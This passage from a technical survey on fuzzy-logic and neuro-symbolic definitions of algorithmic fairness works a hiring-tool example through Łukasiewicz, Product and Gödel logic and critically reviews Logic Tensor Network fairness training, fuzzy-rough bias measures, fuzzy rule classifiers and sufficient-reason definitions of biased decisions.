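The Gödel result is unusual because the men's rate has no effect on it as long as that rate is higher than the women's, so e would be 0.55 whether the tool shortlisted 46% of men or all of them. The result also jumps when the two rates become equal. If the women's rate rises to 59.9%, e is 0.401, but at 60% both implications are fully true and e drops to 0.

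Krasanakis and Papadopoulos overlook the drop to e = 0 when the rates are equal. Their closed formula for Gödel logic is 1 minus the lower rate in every case, which would give e = 0.40 for a tool that shortlists 60% of both sexes. Their derivation correctly starts with implications that equal 1 when the rates are equal, but the next line omits that case. Any equal rates make a system fair in Gödel logic, but they conclude from the formula that, when s is above 0, a system can be fair only if both groups have the perfect value of 1. A tool that shortlists 10% of men and 10% of women is fully fair in Gödel logic, as it is in Product logic.

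The rule for E is optional, so an auditor could still use "1 minus the lower value". This measure suits accuracy, where a poor result for everyone is a fault, but not selection rates, because a company with one place for every ten applicants would score at least 0.9 however evenly it chose. It also does not measure a difference between groups, which E is meant to express.

### Bias and the verdict

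Worst-case bias combines s and e using the t-norm of the chosen logic, and Fair is the strong negation of the result. The table gives the verdicts on the hiring tool for a high and a low degree of group membership.

| s | Logic | e | Worst-case bias | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Łukasiewicz | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | Product | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Gödel | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Łukasiewicz | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
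| 0.05 | Product | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Gödel | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |

When s is 0.05, the same tool is completely fair in one logic and completely unfair in the other two, although its bias in Product logic is barely above 1%.

The conjunction of bias and its strong negation, whose degree is z, must be totally false. This makes Fair all-or-nothing in Product and Gödel logic, where a conjunction is totally false only if one of its parts is. With bias at 0.225 in Product logic, 0.225 × z is 0 only if z is 0. With bias at 0.55 in Gödel logic, the lower of 0.55 and z is 0 only if z is 0. In Łukasiewicz logic, two partly true statements can have a totally false conjunction. With bias at 0.05, z can be as high as 0.95, since 0.05 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.

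So in Product and Gödel logic, if s is above 0, a tool is fair under the worst-case definition only when the two rates are exactly equal. Equal rates can be impossible. For example, if 100 men and 101 women apply and the tool shortlists 60 of the men, no whole number of shortlisted women gives the same rate.

### Where the threshold comes from

Łukasiewicz logic tolerates some gaps without any added clause. The tool is fully fair exactly when its bias is 0, and bias is the larger of s + e − 1 and 0. It follows that

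Fair = 1 exactly when e ≤ 1 − s

Beyond that limit, Fair equals 2 − s − e, so each extra percentage point of gap lowers Fair by 0.01. When s is 0.9, the limit is 0.10. The hiring tool exceeds it by five percentage points, so it scores 0.95. Fair declines gently, and would still be 0.5 at a gap of 60 percentage points.

The limit is the truth degree of not encountering the group, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos note that "encountering" will mean different things in different contexts. Here are four possible meanings:

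| Reading of S | s | Largest gap that counts as fully fair |
|---|---|---|
| The group's share of the population is 5% | 0.05 | 95 points |
| Half of the applicants belong to the group | 0.5 | 50 points |
| A batch of 20 applicants includes at least one member of a 5% group (chance 1 − 0.95²⁰) | 0.64 | 36 points |
| The applicant under assessment is a member | 1 | none |

On the population reading, a tool that shortlists 96% of the majority and 1% of the minority is fully fair. On the last reading, a tool is less than fully fair if the two rates differ by even a tenth of a percentage point. On the batch reading, the verdict also depends on the number of applicants. With 100 applicants instead of 20, the chance that the batch includes a minority member rises above 0.99 and the permitted gap shrinks to less than one point, although the tool treats nobody differently.

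The derivation shows why a fixed limit on the difference between rates fits Łukasiewicz logic, but it cannot justify a particular limit until someone defends how S is interpreted. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos interpret S as the population share in their worked example, though they calculate in Gödel logic, which has no such limit. In Łukasiewicz logic, the system in their example would have been fully fair even without the exception for business necessity, because its discrimination of 0.19 is far below the limit of 0.95.

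The derivation also leaves out the 20% tolerance that prompted it. That tolerance limits a ratio, so it belongs to Product logic. A tolerance there needs the extra predicate Tol, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that its degree could express numerical imprecision. Imprecision might explain a tolerance of 0.001, but hardly one of 0.2.

### Shortlisted or rejected

An auditor could equally start from "women do badly out of this tool" and use the rejection rates, 40% for men and 55% for women, as truth degrees:

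| Logic | e from shortlisting | e from rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | about 0.27 |
| Gödel | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Łukasiewicz logic gives the same result because it always assigns "if men do well, women do well" the same degree of truth as "if women do badly, men do badly".

In the other two logics, the change is small here and Fair is 0 either way. The change can be much larger when a tool selects very few people or almost everyone. Suppose the company uses Product logic with a tolerance of 0.2, and the tool shortlists 6% of men and 4.5% of women. For shortlisting, e is 0.25, so the tool fails. For rejection, the rates are 94% and 95.5%, so e is about 0.016 and the tool passes. If the tool instead shortlists 99% of men and 96% of women, it passes for shortlisting, where e is 0.03, and fails for rejection, where e is 0.75.

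Either choice of outcome can be reasonable. For a scarce benefit such as a job, most people would compare the chances of getting it. For a routine approval that nearly everyone receives, a group refused four times as often has a strong complaint, but the ratio of approval rates barely shows the difference. A definition in Product logic therefore has to specify which outcome the predicate M refers to, and why.

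### Questions for choosing a logic

Few applicants or managers could say whether they prefer Łukasiewicz or Product logic. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos propose asking them instead how truth should weaken when several uncertain statements must all hold at once:

- If adding more uncertain statements would eventually make the whole claim totally false, use Łukasiewicz logic.
- If the claim is no weaker than its weakest part, use Gödel logic.
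- If a kernel of truth always remains, use Product logic.

The 150-step argument about negligible gaps followed these three patterns.

The questions are easy to understand, but they don't show what each answer implies. Someone who says that a kernel of truth always remains has also chosen to compare groups by ratio and to accept a verdict that is either 0 or 1. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos allow for other criteria, such as whether fairness should have intermediate degrees. It might be better still to show people the verdicts on a few example tools and ask which verdicts they can defend.

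Even the proposers apply the questions inconsistently. In their worked example, people want to preserve a minimum kernel of truth, which should lead to Product logic, but the proposers move to Gödel logic. For the example's values, s = 0.05 and e = 0.19, worst-case bias would be 0.0095 in Product logic and 0.05 in Gödel logic.

Basic Logic also covers infinitely many t-norms besides the three standard ones. *A Measure-Theoretic Derivation of Zadeh Fuzzy Logic* (Majumdar, 2026) discusses one that gives "A and B" the degree √(x² + y² − 1), or 0 if the number under the root is negative. It is a rescaled version of the Łukasiewicz t-norm. Under both, combining enough uncertain statements gives 0, so a questionnaire that only tests for this property cannot distinguish them, even though their verdicts differ. In the rescaled logic, "if men do well, women do well" has degree √(1 − 0.36 + 0.2025),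 or about 0.92, so e is about 0.08. With s at 0.9, bias is 0 and the tool is fair to degree 1, compared with 0.95 in the standard Łukasiewicz logic. The largest permitted value of e rises from 0.10 to about 0.44.

### Several groups at once

Suppose the women's overall 45% combines 60% for younger women with 30% for older women. A company that wants to protect all three groups has to merge several results into one, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos offer three ways to do it. The most lenient takes 1 minus the largest bias. They connect it with philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which an arrangement is judged by the position of the worst-off. A stricter rule, Unbias, takes the weak negation of each bias and joins the results with "and". The strictest, Fair, does the same with strong negation.

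The next table compares each group with men as a whole and, for simplicity, sets s at 0.9 for all three.

| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against women | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| Bias against older women | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Bias against younger women | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-off rule | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Unbias | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Fair | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The published formula for Gödel logic would have given a bias of 0.40 against younger women, whose rate is the same as the men's.

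In Łukasiewicz logic, Unbias is 1 minus the sum of the biases, with a minimum of 0. This formalizes a common practice, since auditors often add gaps together, such as those in false positive and false negative rates. The rule counts some disadvantages twice. The bias of 0.05 against women exists only because of the treatment of older women, but the rule subtracts it in addition to the 0.20. The result also depends on how many groups the auditor checks. A tool with a bias of 0.05 against each of 20 groups has an Unbias of 0, so a company could raise its score by checking fewer of them. The worst-off rule avoids this effect because it gives 0.95 whether the tool has a bias of 0.05 against one group or 20, but this also means it cannot distinguish a tool that harms one group from a tool that harms 20.

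### Two measures from the literature

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also use their scheme to reinterpret existing measures, including ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019 for tools that give each person a score. Within each group, an auditor can plot the share of qualified people who pass against the share of unqualified people who pass, for every possible cut-off score. The result is called an ROC curve, and ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves.

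At each point, ABROCA takes the difference between the groups' pass rates, which is the Łukasiewicz measure of discrimination. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos replace the difference with the Product version, 1 minus the ratio, to get RBROCA (R for "relative"). RBROCA gives more weight to gaps where few qualified people pass. Pass rates of 10% and 20% differ by 10 points, as do rates of 80% and 90%, but 1 minus the ratio is 0.50 for the first pair and about 0.11 for the second. In tests on synthetic data, ABROCA closely followed the simple difference between the areas under the two curves, while RBROCA followed a different pattern. This confirms that the two measures differ but doesn't show which one measures unfairness better.

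They argue for the Product version partly because they know of no way to model the necessary probability theory in Łukasiewicz logic. But they overlook work they cite, in which Hájek and colleagues built a theory of probability on an extension of Łukasiewicz logic. That theory covers only statements that are simply true or false, so it would have to be extended to handle ABROCA, which averages graded statements.

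The other example is a 2012 criterion from Hooker and Williams that combines concern for the worst-off with concern for the total benefit. Each person has a utility u, a number for how well they do. The criterion takes the larger of u and u_min + δ for each person, adds these up, and subtracts δ once, where u_min is the lowest utility and δ is a tolerance. Gains to a better-off person therefore count only when that person is more than δ above u_min. For example, if two people have utilities of 0.2 and 0.3 and δ is 0.2, each counts as 0.4 and the criterion equals 0.6. Raising the better-off person to 0.4 leaves it at 0.6, while raising the worse-off person to 0.25 increases it to 0.7.

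Hooker and Williams admitted that people would disagree about δ. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos rewrite the criterion in Łukasiewicz logic so that δ becomes the truth degree of a statement about inequity. They calculate that this reading requires u_min to be at least (1 − δ)/2, or 0.4 in the example. But when both people have a utility of 0.4, the original criterion equals 1.0 and the rewritten one 0.8, so the two no longer agree at the point where this reading becomes possible. Their alternative version is a new criterion rather than an explanation of the old one. It responds to differences between people with high utilities and falls to 0 for low utilities.

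### An objection to combining degrees

All these calculations assume that the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. Logicians call this property truth-functionality, and many philosophers deny that vague statements have it. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, so "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is also borderline, because it only repeats the first statement. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the colours exclude each other. The two conjunctions therefore differ in truth even though their parts are equally borderline.

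The same thing happens with the groups in a fairness definition. Suppose a 45-year-old is both an "older worker" and a "younger worker" to degree 0.5. "Older and older" should have degree 0.5, and "older and younger" should have degree 0. The Gödel t-norm gives 0.5 for both conjunctions, the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0, and the Product t-norm gives 0.25.

Majumdar shows where this problem comes from when degrees are shares of a whole. Say that 90% of a tool's cases involve a woman and 15% involve discrimination. At least 5% of the cases must then involve both, because the two groups of cases would otherwise add up to more than 100%. At most 15% can. In general, if the shares are x and y, the overlap can have any value in the interval

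[max(x + y − 1, 0), min(x, y)]

The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the lower end of the range, and the Gödel t-norm gives the upper end. The Product t-norm, which gives 13.5% here, is correct if the two features are statistically independent. On this reading, choosing a logic means guessing how often the two features occur together. Anyone who uses Łukasiewicz logic assumes that women are discriminated against as rarely as the totals allow, which is the most favourable assumption for the company, while anyone who uses Gödel logic assumes that it happens as often as the totals allow.

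Any formula that uses only the two shares will sometimes be wrong by at least 25 points, because when both shares are 50%, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 50%. Majumdar proves that the Product t-norm is never wrong by more than 25 points for two statements, while the other two t-norms can be wrong by 50. A related theorem, which matches Fine's example, shows that a rule cannot always give both "A and A" the degree of A and "A and not A" the degree 0 if it always stays within the interval and never falls when x or y rises.

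Some philosophers conclude that degrees of truth should behave like probabilities. Dorothy Edgington calls such degrees "verities" and defines them as closeness to clear truth. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not say where verities come from or why they should follow the laws of probability, and look for an answer in how people's concepts relate to each other. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) propose another answer in *Quantitative supervaluationism*. A vague word can be made exact in many ways, each weighted by how well it fits the word's meaning. A sentence's degree of truth is the total weight of the ways that make it true. For the 45-year-old, the cut-off ages that make this person an older worker might have half the weight. No cut-off makes a person both older and younger, so "older and younger" correctly gets degree 0.

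*Intransitivity and Vagueness* treats a degree as an average, the expected truth of a statement over many possible situations with the same objective facts. It finds that no function gives the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts alone. The same problem arises when a company collects truth degrees from a panel. If five of ten members agree that a tool discriminates and five agree that the group is vulnerable, anywhere from none to five could agree with both.

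Basic Logic also has a second, weaker "and", which always takes the lower of two degrees. Łukasiewicz logic can therefore give "older and older" degree 0.5 with the weaker "and", and "older and younger" degree 0 with the ordinary one. But someone must choose the right connective for each sentence. To do that, they must know how the statements are related, which can't be worked out from their degrees. In some cases, neither connective fits. If a worker's age and health are both borderline, "older and in poor health" could reasonably have any degree from 0 to 0.5.

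Hájek and colleagues base a better reply on their treatment of "rain is probable" as a graded statement. A fuzzy logic can calculate the degree of "A is probable and B is probable" from the degrees of its two parts, but "A-and-B is probable" is a single graded statement, whose degree has to come from the probability of the joint event. Their theory contains both kinds of statement, and they prove that the interpretations satisfying its axioms are exactly the ones in which the degrees of "is probable" statements form a probability function. The reply shows that a truth-functional logic can use probabilities without contradiction. It does not end the philosophical dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists unsolved problems for theories of degrees, such as how to justify the particular numbers.

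The reply works better for some parts of the fairness definition than for others. It works for the calculation of e, which compares rates in two groups that do not overlap. It works less well for Bias, where "S & E" joins two statements about the deployment, that the system encounters the group and that it discriminates. The degree of "S & E" is a legitimate summary of those two judgments, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of cases in which a woman suffers discrimination. An auditor who wants that share has to count it from individual records, and can then use it directly as the degree of a single predicate.

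## Fairness rules built into a model during training

The truth degrees so far came from counting decisions or from people's judgments, but a neural network can also produce them. A developer can then write a fairness rule as a formula and train the network until the formula is nearly true, so that the rule shapes the decisions instead of only serving to check them afterwards. Researchers call such combinations of logic and neural networks neuro-symbolic.

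### How a Logic Tensor Network learns a predicate

In a Logic Tensor Network (LTN), a neural network computes the truth degree of one or more predicates. For the hiring tool, let C(x) mean "x should be shortlisted". The network takes numbers that describe an applicant, such as years of experience, and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the LTN treats as the truth degree of C(x). Two formulas connect these degrees to past decisions:

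- Everyone whom the company shortlisted in the past satisfies C.
- Nobody whom the company rejected in the past satisfies C.

If C has degree 0.3 for a rejected applicant, the second formula holds for that applicant to degree 0.7. Training changes the network in small steps that raise the combined truth degree of the formulas. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) describes the aim as making "all constraints jointly approach truth value 1". A fairness rule is one more formula in the set, and its weight determines how much it counts.

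"Every" has an unusual meaning here. Instead of taking the lowest degree among the n people, LTNs usually calculate a kind of average:

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the truth degree for person i, and p sets how strict "every" is. For four people with degrees 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.70, the ordinary average, when p is 1, and 0.26 when p is 7. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest degree, 0.1.

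The network learns the interpretation of C from data, but the designer chooses the data, the protected group, the connectives, p and the weights. The choice of data alone can change what C means. In a worked example about loans in *Fair Classification with Explicit Constraints*, Greco (2024) defines "good credit" by whether a person in a census earned more than $50,000, and calls this a proxy.

A network that satisfies every formula may still have learned something unintended. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) warns that constraints can allow several interpretations of the same concepts. For example, a hiring tool could satisfy a parity rule by shortlisting extra women at random, because the rule does not mention qualifications.

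### Statistical parity as a formula

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, applied LTNs to fairness before Greco did. According to the survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained a network without fairness rules, used its truth degrees as a proxy for similarity between people, and then added formulas that required equal treatment. The weakness of this method is that its measure of similarity comes partly from a biased network.

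Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, instead wrote statistical parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, as a single formula:

∀x (Priv(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unpriv(x) → C(x))

Priv and Unpriv, which stand for the privileged and unprivileged groups, are fixed at 0 or 1 for each person, and only C changes during training. Read literally, the formula requires "every man is shortlisted" and "every woman is shortlisted" to be equally true. In classical logic, this would barely constrain shortlisting rates, since both statements are false once the tool rejects one man and one woman. The formula constrains rates because it computes "every" as an average.

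Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and for simplicity let C be 1 for those shortlisted and 0 for the rest. "If x is a man, x is shortlisted" is true of the 60 shortlisted men and of all 100 women, because they are not men, so its average truth value is 160/200, or 0.80. The corresponding statement about women has an average of 145/200, or 0.725. Raising the women's selection rate to 60% would make the two averages equal.

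The formula works here only because the groups are the same size. If there were 200 men and 100 women, still selected at rates of 60% and 45%, the tool would reject 80 men and 55 women. The averages would become 220/300 (about 0.73) for men and 245/300 (about 0.82) for women, so the formula would make the women look better off. The formula is fully true when the tool rejects equal numbers from each group, such as 55 men and 55 women. The selection rates would then be 72.5% for men and 45% for women, with an impact ratio of 0.62.

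That is a serious problem for Adult, a dataset of census records used in the experiments, because about two thirds of the people in it are men. Applied literally, the formula would have pushed the network to approve more men. Greco and colleagues measured near-parity on Adult, so their training code may have included a step missing from the formula, such as balancing each batch of examples by sex. They mention only that batches should contain people from both groups.

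Greco also tested a version that averages over each group separately, which avoids the problem of size. In theory it is the better translation of statistical parity, but preliminary tests gave considerably worse results for both fairness and accuracy. Another version applied the rule separately to people with positive and negative labels and barely improved parity. This is unsurprising because equalized odds is based on equal treatment within each label, and it can hold while selection rates differ between groups.

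### Accuracy and parity on three datasets

Greco and colleagues trained models to predict whether income exceeds $50,000 on the Adult dataset (45,222 people), reoffending on COMPAS (7,918 defendants) and credit risk on German (1,000 people). The protected feature was race in COMPAS and gender in the other two. They kept the weight of the classification formulas at 1 and varied the weight of the fairness formula. On Adult, the model reached near-parity at a fairness weight of about 2.7.

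| Dataset | Impact ratio, before and after | Difference in rates, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.362 → 0.949 | 0.200 → 0.012 | 0.805 → 0.823 |
| COMPAS | 0.805 → 0.957 | 0.095 → 0.020 | 0.631 → 0.643 |
| German | 0.907 → 0.966 | 0.067 → 0.021 | 0.675 → 0.699 |

The gaps nearly disappear and accuracy rises slightly. Greco and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained network overfitted its training data and that the fairness formula limited the overfitting.

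Three problems make these figures somewhat less convincing. The "before" values for parity are identical to those of the recorded labels, so they seem to describe the datasets rather than an unconstrained network. The researchers also chose the weight that gave the best fairness result, which makes the "after" values a best case. Finally, the accuracy on the German dataset is unimpressive because about 70% of the people in it have good credit, so a bank that approved everyone would be just as accurate and would have perfect parity.

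The researchers compared the LTN with other methods using results copied from the original papers, without rerunning the models. These methods included FNNC, a neural network whose training loss includes fairness constraints, and methods that learn a fairer representation of the data. On Adult, FNNC did better than the LTN, and the LTN was more accurate than the rest. Differences in data preparation could easily affect this ranking. Requiring an impact ratio above 0.8 was a good decision, because the COMPAS and German labels already meet that threshold.

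Greco later ran a cleaner test on equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified people only. The formula needs one extra condition on each side, "and x has a positive label". The baseline was the same network with the fairness weight set to 0. With one choice of implication, the gap on Adult fell from 0.134 to 0.013, while accuracy rose from 0.813 to 0.816. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.179 to 0.025 and accuracy fell from 0.647 to 0.633. Training on equal opportunity did not also close the gap in overall selection rates.

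### Which operators worked

In Basic Logic, the choice of "and" determines "if … then", but an LTN designer can choose them separately. Greco and colleagues got their best results with "and" from Product logic, "if … then" from Gödel logic, and the standard negation, which turns a degree x into 1 − x. None of the logics in the earlier sections has this combination, so theorems about them may not apply to it.

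Greco compared five implications. The next table applies each of them to the parity formula for 100 men and 100 women. The degree of "↔" is the product of the degrees of its two directions.

| Implication | Degree with rates of 60% and 45% | Degree with 60% for both | Result on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.725 | 1 | Near-parity, accuracy kept |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.925 | 1 | Similar parity, slightly less accurate |
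| Reichenbach: 1 − x + xy | 0.667 | 0.706 | Similar parity, slightly less accurate |
| Goguen (the Product residuum) | 0.906 | 1 | Failed |
| Kleene–Dienes: max(1 − x, y) | 0.58 | 0.64 | Failed |

Greco attributes the success of the Gödel implication to how it makes "if x is a man, x is shortlisted" truer. Training can do this by raising the truth value of the conclusion or lowering that of the condition. Only raising the conclusion helps, because nobody's group changes, and training with the Gödel implication only raises the conclusion.

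But this can't explain the differences, because when membership is exactly 0 or 1, all five implications give 1 for non-members and the degree of C(x) for members. They differ only at the "↔", where training can change both sides. The truth value of the Gödel "↔" equals that of the lower side unless the two sides are exactly equal, so training raises the lower side and leaves the higher one unchanged.

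The arithmetic suggests why Kleene–Dienes failed. With groups of equal size, its degree is the product of the two sides, so it rises when a tool approves more people of either sex. A tool that shortlists 90% of men and 45% of women scores 0.69, above the 0.64 for a tool that shortlists 60% of both. Reichenbach has the same fault in a milder form (0.712 against 0.706) but still worked, perhaps because the classification formulas discourage approving everyone. Goguen's failure is puzzling, because its values are close to those of Łukasiewicz.

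The best operator also depended on the fairness definition. For equal opportunity on the Adult dataset, the Reichenbach operator gave an accuracy of 0.840 with a gap of 0.016, while Łukasiewicz only reduced the gap from 0.118 to 0.068. With Gödel, the best point to stop training differed for each weight.

The results for "every" are easier to explain. Setting p to 1 worked better than setting it to 3, 5 or 7. Statistical parity compares averages, whereas a high p makes training concentrate on a few people with extreme scores.

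### From parity to causes

Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, used LTN formulas for counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision would stay the same if the person's sex or race were different. Testing this takes more than changing the recorded sex or race, because a person of another sex might also have had a different degree or career. Their method takes altered versions of each person from any causal model the developer chooses, and the formulas require the network to treat the original and the altered person alike. On three datasets, it achieved better counterfactual fairness than three recent methods. In a longer version from March 2026, Heilmann and colleagues extend the use of logical queries on the trained network, so that an auditor can check how true a new formula is. The results still depend on whether the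 causal model describes the altered person realistically.

That is especially hard for text such as a CV. *Counterfactual Latent Representations* proposes converting the text into numbers, linking some of them to a causal diagram, and training another network to change those numbers as the diagram requires.

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) write down how they think bias entered the data instead of choosing a fairness definition. They use probabilities rather than truth degrees. One rule might state that lenders wrongly reject 10% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay. If the network gives Mary, an applicant from one of these neighbourhoods, a 0.8 probability of being able to repay, the program predicts a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance that the records show an approval. Training compares this 0.72 with the biased record, so the network can learn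 to predict who is able to repay rather than whom lenders approved.

The 10% figure is a claim about lenders that evidence could disprove. When the researchers created data with a bias rate of 30%, the method worked best if they assumed 30%, and small errors did little harm. But nobody can determine the rate from the records alone. If lenders approved half of a group, perhaps half could repay and there was no bias, or perhaps 62.5% could repay and lenders wrongly rejected a fifth of them. Telling these cases apart requires outside knowledge or a sample of unbiased labels.

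Adriaensen and colleagues had such labels, the real exam results, for 856 students. Other researchers had primed people to underrate male students and then asked them to guess who passed. When trained on these guesses, the method predicted the real results better than rival ways of reducing bias did, but the rivals looked better when tested on the guesses. The accuracy figures for the COMPAS and German datasets could mislead in the same way if their labels are biased.

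### Similarity between people

Rough sets use degrees differently and involve no neural network. Suppose two applicants have identical records, but the company shortlisted one and rejected the other. Nothing in their records accounts for the different decisions, so both applicants lie in the "boundary region" of the set of shortlisted people. Fuzzy-rough sets replace "identical" with a degree of similarity between two objects (*GBFRS*, 2025).

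Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues measure how much the boundary region changes when an auditor deletes a protected feature. If sex is the only recorded difference between a shortlisted man and a rejected woman, deleting it makes their records identical and puts both in the boundary region. A large change suggests the decisions depended on sex. The group version of the measure adds up the changes within each group and treats the difference between the totals as bias.

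This measure detected group bias in synthetic data. On the Adult dataset, it found more disparity between white and black people than between men and women, whereas the usual measures find the reverse. This may be because the dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so an auditor who deletes only the sex column removes little information about sex. In that case, a low score would mean that sex is easy to reconstruct, and would be little evidence of fairness.

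Comparing totals can also hide discrimination. For example, the company might shortlist all ten men and reject all ten women in a group whose records are otherwise identical. Deleting the sex attribute moves all 20 people into the boundary region. The change is the same for men and women, so the difference between the two changes is 0.

### Membership of a category

Fuzzy rule classifiers treat ordinary categories, such as "high income", as matters of degree. A bank's rules might be "if savings are low and the loan is large, predict a bad risk" and "if income is high, predict a good risk". Suppose an applicant's savings are low to degree 0.8 and the loan is large to degree 0.5. Multiplying these degrees gives the first rule a strength of 0.4. If "high income" rises evenly from 0 at $40,000 to 1 at $80,000, an income of $60,000 gives the second rule a strength of 0.5. In a common design, the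 classifier uses the stronger rule's prediction, so it classifies the applicant as a good risk. If "high income" instead reaches 1 at $100,000, the second rule's strength is only 0.33, and the classifier predicts a bad risk for the same applicant.

A group at Osaka Metropolitan University uses evolutionary search to find good sets of such rules, generating many candidates, then keeping and varying the better ones. In *Incorporating Fairness Measures into Multiobjective Fuzzy Genetics-based Machine Learning*, Nishiura, Masuyama and colleagues (2022) added two fairness measures to a search that already considered accuracy and interpretability. In *A study on fuzzy classifier design considering interpretability and fairness*, Konishi, Masuyama and Nojima (2025) used another search method to find accurate classifiers with varied levels of interpretability and fairness.

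The group's latest study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems* in February 2026. Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement, *Fair decisions, clear reasons* (2026), describes tests on four datasets covering income, credit risk, reoffending and responses to a bank's marketing. Takeru Konishi, the first author, says the models outperformed others in accuracy and fairness, but the announcement gives no scores.

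The search produces a range of compromises between accuracy and fairness. Suppose classifier A has 84% accuracy and a 15-point gap between groups, B has 82% and 5 points, and C has 81% and 8 points. The search discards C because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A is more accurate than B but has a larger gap, so the bank has to decide whether to give up two points of accuracy to narrow the gap by ten. An LTN developer faces the same decision when setting the fairness weight, but has to train the network at several weights to see the options.

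*In-Processing Neuro-Fuzzy Approaches for Fairness-Aware and Explainable Machine Learning* (Shah, 2026) combines fuzzy rules with neural networks. The rules estimate how strongly a protected feature influences the network's predictions, and training penalizes that influence. On the Adult, COMPAS and German datasets, the method reduced disparities between groups while accuracy stayed close to that of standard models.

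### What a fairness score describes

The number 0.7 could appear in any of these systems:

| Statement true to degree 0.7 | What the number describes | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| "This applicant should be shortlisted" (LTN) | The network's confidence | Retraining with another weight or implication |
| "These two applicants are alike" (fuzzy-rough sets) | The similarity of their records | Adding or deleting a column |
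| "This income is high" (fuzzy rules) | A position on a scale | Moving the limits of "high" |

None of these is a probability, but people easily mistake a network's confidence for one. Suppose the company used to shortlist 70% of applicants with a certain profile. A network trained to estimate probabilities would return 0.7 for them, but an LTN with p = 1 may return a value closer to 1. If the training data has as many past successes as rejections and both count equally, raising C for this profile gains more from the 70% who were shortlisted than it loses from the 30% who were rejected, so training pushes C towards 1.

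A fairness formula can also be almost fully true of a tool that produces very unequal decisions. Suppose C is 0.51 for each of 100 men and 0.49 for each of 100 women. The two sides of the parity formula have truth values of 0.755 and 0.745, so the formula is true to degree 0.99 under the Łukasiewicz implication. If the company shortlists everyone above 0.5, it shortlists all the men and none of the women. An auditor therefore has to count actual decisions, preferably about people whose records were not used in training.

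The effect of requiring equal prediction rates depends on what the predictions are used for. In the Adult census data, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a network that predicts high incomes equally often for both is deliberately inaccurate about the people in the census. If the same network were used to grant loans, it might correct an old disadvantage, or it might give loans to people who can't repay them. The census data can't be used to tell which, because they don't record who repaid a loan.

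## Fairness as a decision with a permissible reason

A rejected applicant usually wants to know the reason for the rejection, which neither a gap between selection rates nor the truth degree of a parity formula provides. Another family of definitions calls a decision fair when it has a permissible reason. The predicates in these definitions are either true or false, so they need no truth degrees. Applying them requires facts about the deployment, and adding one fact can reverse a verdict.

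### Sufficient reasons

Some of a person's features form a sufficient reason for a decision if they guarantee it whatever the person's other features are. The reason is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. If κ is the decision rule, x the person and S the set of features, S is a sufficient reason for the decision κ(x) when:

for every person y, if y agrees with x on S, then κ(y) = κ(x)

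*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a hypothetical college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich town. His admission has two minimal sufficient reasons, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town". Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her two reasons are "good grades and passed the exam" and "good grades and rich town".

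Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. Bob's admission is therefore biased, and Lisa's is not. But one of the reasons for Lisa's admission includes a protected feature, her home town, and they prove that this implies the college's rule would make a biased decision about somebody else.

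A decision can have several sufficient reasons, only some of which are permissible. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses loans to the unemployed and to all women. When an unemployed woman complains, the bank replies that it would have refused an unemployed man too, and she replies that being a woman was enough for a refusal. Both are right. The decision is existentially fair, because at least one minimal reason for it contains no protected feature. It is not universally fair, because that would require every minimal reason to be free of protected features.

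### How facts about the world change the verdict

The definition of a sufficient reason refers to "every person y", so it depends on which people y can be. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) restricts y to people who could exist.

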